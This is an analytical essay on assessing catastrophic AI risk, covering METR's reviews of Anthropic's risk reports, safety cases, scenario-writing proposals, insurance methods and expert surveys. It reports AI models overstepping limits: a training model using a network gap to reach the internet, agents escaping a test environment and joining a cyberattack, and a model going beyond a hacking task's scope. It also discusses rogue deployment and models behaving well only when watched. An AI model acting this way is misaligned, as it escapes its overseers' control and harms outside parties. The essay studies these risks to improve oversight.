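In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the process.

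Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

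If the risk is judged low because models lack the capability to cause a catastrophe, that judgement may no longer hold for a more capable model, even one that is no more likely to misbehave. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 0.1% chance that it is capable of succeeding, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 20,000. If a later model has a 20% chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 100.

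In practice the other numbers may not stay the same. Unlike safeguards against human users, safeguards against a model have to keep working as the model becomes more capable each year. The share of harm they miss may therefore rise just as the model becomes able to do more harm. A developer then needs positive evidence that the model is aligned or that the safeguards work, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

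METR's successive assessments suggest that the argument from limited ability is weakening:

- In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for which Anthropic had rated the risk "very low but not negligible". METR's agreement already rested partly on the models' limited abilities.
- Between March and June 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing.
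- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

A minimal rogue deployment is far from a catastrophe, and an early warning threshold is meant to be reached before one. But once outside reviewers are unsure whether a developer's models have passed the first warning level, the developer cannot argue for much longer that the models are safe because their ability is limited. Anthropic's best task-based measures of research ability also no longer have room to show improvement, so they cannot support that argument.

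The gap between reports adds to the problem. Anthropic's first two came six months apart, and at the current pace the length of tasks that models can finish roughly triples in that time. An argument that relies on a model's limited ability therefore needs an expiry date or, better, a specified test result that would invalidate it. Anthropic does list sudden changes in capability among the report's limitations, and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

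### An assumption that failed in September

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained internet access it was not supposed to have. While working on an information-search task, it used a gap in the network restrictions to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, its second such pause in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

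The first had followed an incident in July, when thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced better security and monitoring on 18 August, about a month before the September incident.

OpenAI had a safety case, a written argument that the training run was safe. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the argument rested on two assumptions: the model had no way to reach the live internet, and OpenAI's monitors would notice if it ever got through. The incident proved the first assumption false. Because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it could see which part of the argument had failed and what it had to fix before resuming. It restarted training on 1 October with the internet blocked, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's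 *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

Threat modellers can learn from this incident even though it did little known damage. OpenAI's account does not imply that the model wanted to escape or harm anyone. It was working on a search task, and the forbidden route helped. A scenario that starts from a hostile goal would miss this, as would a search for deliberate sabotage. The incident was also a small failure of containment, a category Meta still lists among its emerging scenarios, and it provides a real case from which to develop a test.

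The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), those incidents and the three break-ins the company had disclosed in July reflect both a failure of operational security and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

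Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Measured rates are rare in this field. This one applies only to a model running without its normal safeguards that testers had told to hack something, so it is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary work. Anthropic published its risk report ten days after the institute disclosed these runs, and had not yet examined their records.

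None of these events provides a probability of catastrophe. Sending questions to a chatbot is far from causing one, and the steps in between remain as uncertain as before. But analysts can revise the beginning of the scenario. They should give less weight to the assumption that barriers hold, and more to harm that results simply from a model's persistence in finishing a task.

### Whether to act without a precedent

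Some critics think scenarios like these are too speculative to guide decisions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. There are no similar past events from which to calculate a rate, and no established theory from which to derive one.

The theory can also be hard to disprove, because misbehaviour counts as evidence of danger and good behaviour may mean the model is hiding something. An analyst who accepts both inferences will never conclude that a model is safe. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models partly address this problem, because researchers know in advance that the model is misaligned and can check whether their methods detect it. But deliberate misalignment may be easier to notice than misalignment that arises by itself.

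Opponents of this view reply that loss of control is by definition something people cannot feasibly undo, so the first conclusive evidence might arrive too late to use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may mean adopting measures that prove useless or harmful, while waiting may leave society unprepared. Mowshowitz would like risk reports to assess future models and what developers must do before building them. Anthropic's August assessment covers the danger from existing models, including what they might do to influence later ones.

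The sceptics are right that nobody can defend a particular probability of catastrophe from loss of control. A government deciding whether to ban a whole class of models would badly need one, but OpenAI did not in September, when it only had to know that its safety case relied on a barrier that had failed. In responding, it lost 11 days of training on its best models. Developers could agree in advance on more such rules, naming the assumptions they rely on and what they will stop doing if one proves false.

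Rules of this kind work only if somebody notices the failure. Unlike a gap in a network, a model that had learned to behave well only under observation might leave no records for engineers to inspect.

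## The search for scenarios nobody has listed

Whether analysts start from catastrophes or from capabilities, they can assess only the dangers that somebody has thought of. A model that hides its misbehaviour is one case of this problem. Companies' published frameworks offer little help, since none of the twelve SaferAI assessed scored above 10% for finding unknown risks.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making imagination a routine part of risk analysis. One team would write detailed stories about catastrophes that have never happened, insurance underwriters would separately estimate how likely and how costly each one is, and the cycle would repeat. This is intended to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than the worst event on record.

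### Insurers and an attack that never happened

The proposal is modelled on an exercise that US insurers already carry out. The attacks of September 2001 cost the insurance industry about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and insurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. In 2002 Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing the largest losses.

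Insurers normally estimate future losses from past claims, but there are few claims for terrorism, so every year since 2017 the U.S. Treasury has described an invented attack and asked insurers what it would cost them. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium. The Treasury specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, so insurers could work out which of their policies covered buildings and workers in the affected area. According to the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), large insurers must answer, and the attack is new each year.

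This year's scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) projects losses that add up to about $14.6 billion. Property damage and injuries to workers account for only $1.6 billion of this, and nearly all the rest is cyber losses. An analyst who had imagined only the physical attack would have missed most of the projected losses.

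The Treasury asks insurers only about losses, not how likely the attack is or what they would charge to cover it, so the exercise is a precedent for only half of the underwriters' job in the proposal. To estimate frequencies, the U.S. Treasury uses a modelling tool that simulates cyberattacks thousands of times. For a ransomware attack through an email provider, the tool gave 23 small insurers a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing more than $1.7 billion in total. The tool's designers had some experience to draw on because criminals have carried out similar attacks, but they would have much less for a new kind of AI catastrophe.

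### A cycle of stories and estimates

In the proposed cycle, an agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a story setting out what each person and AI system does. One example from Carpenter and colleagues follows a terrorist who uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. Underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds their estimate to those for past events, publishes the story and the new total, and starts another story.

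Ideally, each story includes a point where somebody could have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, the terrorist's request to the model could alert security agencies, which could then check laboratories and warn passengers. The story can suggest a safeguard even if nobody trusts the estimate of its probability.

Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the process on AI. SaferAI's cyber study similarly had analysts choose the scenarios and other people estimate the numbers. But the analysts deliberately chose common types of attack, so they were not searching for anything new.

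### What imagined events add to the total

The mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss over a period is the sum of a random number of events, each of a random size:

total loss = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of events and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If events of one kind occur λ times a year on average and the average loss per event is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year.

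Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those that "God alone knows". Speculation moves events from the third group to the second. The hypothetical example below includes one kind of event that people have observed and two that they have only imagined.

| Event | Frequency | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
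| Observed | Once in 5 years | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Imagined, severe | Once in 100 years | $50 billion | $500 million |
| Imagined, extreme | Once in 1,000 years | $300 billion | $300 million |

The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but an analyst who counts only observed events will estimate it at $200 million. The analyst is unlikely to learn of the mistake from experience soon, because there is an 80% chance that neither imagined event will occur in the next 20 years.

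An analyst without a formal process might still think of some of these events. The error for each kind of event is then (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where π is the share of the imagined risk that the analyst takes into account anyway. When π is 0.25, the total error is −0.75 × $800 million, or −$600 million, and the analyst's estimate is $400 million.

The analyst will underestimate year-to-year variation even more. If every event of a given kind costs the same, the standard deviation of yearly losses is about $0.4 billion for the observed events alone and $10.7 billion for all three kinds. An insurer that ignored the imagined events could therefore hold far too little in reserve.

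However, the formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the true figure. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume the mistakes average out to zero. Suppose the two imagined events add only $100 million a year, not the $800 million the underwriters estimated. The true total is then $300 million, so the analyst who ignored the events is wrong by $100 million and the agency that included them is wrong by $700 million. Including imagined events improves the estimate only if the underwriters are reasonably accurate.

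The method also covers only sudden losses. The full model has a term for gradual change, but speculation omits it by design, so the total would not include a slow polycrisis of the kind Bales describes.

### Why the storytellers do not set the odds

A team that has spent weeks on a story may come to find it convincing, so Carpenter and colleagues want separate underwriters, who can be more sceptical, to judge it and, if necessary, give it a frequency close to zero. They also prefer each round of storytelling to be independent of earlier ones, since a team that builds on old stories may lose the benefit of a different approach.

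Detail can raise or lower an estimate of risk. Someone who has never considered an attack on data centres gives it no weight, and a step-by-step account can show that it deserves some. In the other direction, an official might think there is a 5% chance each year of a nerve agent attack that uses AI. An underwriter reads a step-by-step account of such an attack and estimates a 20% chance that somebody tries, a 50% chance that a model gives enough help, a 20% chance of getting access to a suitable laboratory, a 20% chance of making the agent, and a 50% chance of releasing it without being caught. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.2%, so the official has to explain the other 4.8 percentage points.

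The official may have a good answer, because the story describes only one route. Ten separate, equally likely routes would bring the total to 2%. The Atlanta bomb is an extreme case of the same problem, since the chance of that exact bomb exploding at that corner at 11:00 on that day is practically zero. A useful frequency therefore has to cover a class of similar attacks. If the class is too narrow, the estimate is too low, and if two stories' classes overlap, the agency counts some attacks twice. Carpenter and colleagues ask how much detail is enough but do not give a definite answer.

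If the storytellers describe a catastrophe with ten times the loss, the sceptical underwriters must cut its estimated probability by more than a factor of ten for the expected loss to fall. The paper gives a formula for when sceptical underwriters improve the estimate, but the printed version requires a negative number to exceed a positive one.

### Whether more stories make risks feel likelier

Even when the two groups are separate, the underwriters have to read the stories and can be swayed by them. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it. They may even rate a detailed story as more likely than the broader event it belongs to, which it cannot be. An agency that published a new catastrophe scenario every month could therefore raise everyone's estimates without learning anything about the world. A similar effect may explain why quite different AI capabilities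 raised the forecasts by similar amounts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that anxious underwriters could push the total past a "red line" at which a regulator would delay or prohibit AI. In their model, this is more likely in the early rounds. They also warn that storytellers may favour events that are dramatic or resemble familiar disasters. They recommend diverse teams and audits of how storytellers choose their stories.

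Researchers could test how well underwriters resist a vivid story by giving half of them the full subway story and the other half one sentence about a nerve agent attack on any city's public transport. The first event is a special case of the second, so it cannot be more likely. If the underwriters who read the full story gave a higher probability on average, the storytelling would be inflating their estimates.

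Another drawback of publishing the stories is that attackers could learn from them. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might choose harms that its overseers had not imagined. They suggest keeping some stories private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

### What 272 experts said about 24 broad risks

Analysts can avoid vivid stories by asking about broad categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 that asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 such categories. The categories came from an MIT repository that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

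For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the five risks with the highest expected severity.

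| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, five still had more than a 10% chance, and none fell below 5%.

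MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. That conclusion depends on reliable probabilities, but Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as expert belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies". The experts had no track record as forecasters, and some nominated themselves, so people who worry about AI may be overrepresented.

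The broad categories make the figures even harder to use. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons to one person misusing a chatbot, so experts may have had different disasters in mind when they gave their numbers. A developer cannot derive a test or a capability threshold from the 21% figure. The ranking is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals for all four risks in the table overlap.

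The figures also can't be added together, because the risks overlap and one disaster could lead to another. An AI-designed biological weapon, for example, would fit both of the first two rows. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The study did not ask how the risks depend on each other.

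A survey with a fixed list of 24 risks cannot discover a 25th, but a broad category on that list includes attacks that nobody has thought of, which a collection of specific scenarios cannot do. An agency could use the survey to check its own scenarios. If its scenarios for weapons and cyberattacks added up to a 3% chance of catastrophe over five years and the surveyed experts estimated 21%, either the scenarios would be missing most of the danger or the experts would be overestimating it. The agency could then ask the experts which attacks they had in mind.

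### Watching how people use models

A bottom-up alternative is to look for scenarios in how people use a model. Carpenter and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Toby Shevlane and others warn that users might find applications the developer did not foresee. After release, the developer can group conversations by purpose, look for groups that are new or growing quickly, and ask specialists whether any of them could lead to severe harm. This also avoids the thousands of combinations that a list of capabilities produces.

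A developer monitoring for known kinds of misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon, already knows what to look for. A new kind may be both rare and hard to recognise. If one conversation in a million involves a new method of attack, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one. The developer would need to sample three million for a 95% chance. Software can scan every conversation, but somebody still has to realise that an ordinary-looking exchange is part of an attack. Attackers can also divide the work among several companies' models, or download a model and run it where its developer keeps no records.

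Records are little use if nobody has a reason to check them. A good scenario in which a model escaped through a test's internet connection might have led Anthropic to check its test records sooner and find its models' break-ins.

Monitoring is most useful for harms that start small, such as a new type of fraud, because the developer can study the first cases and respond before many more occur. With a contagious pathogen, the first successful attack could be catastrophic, so the developer would have to recognise the attacker's preparations.
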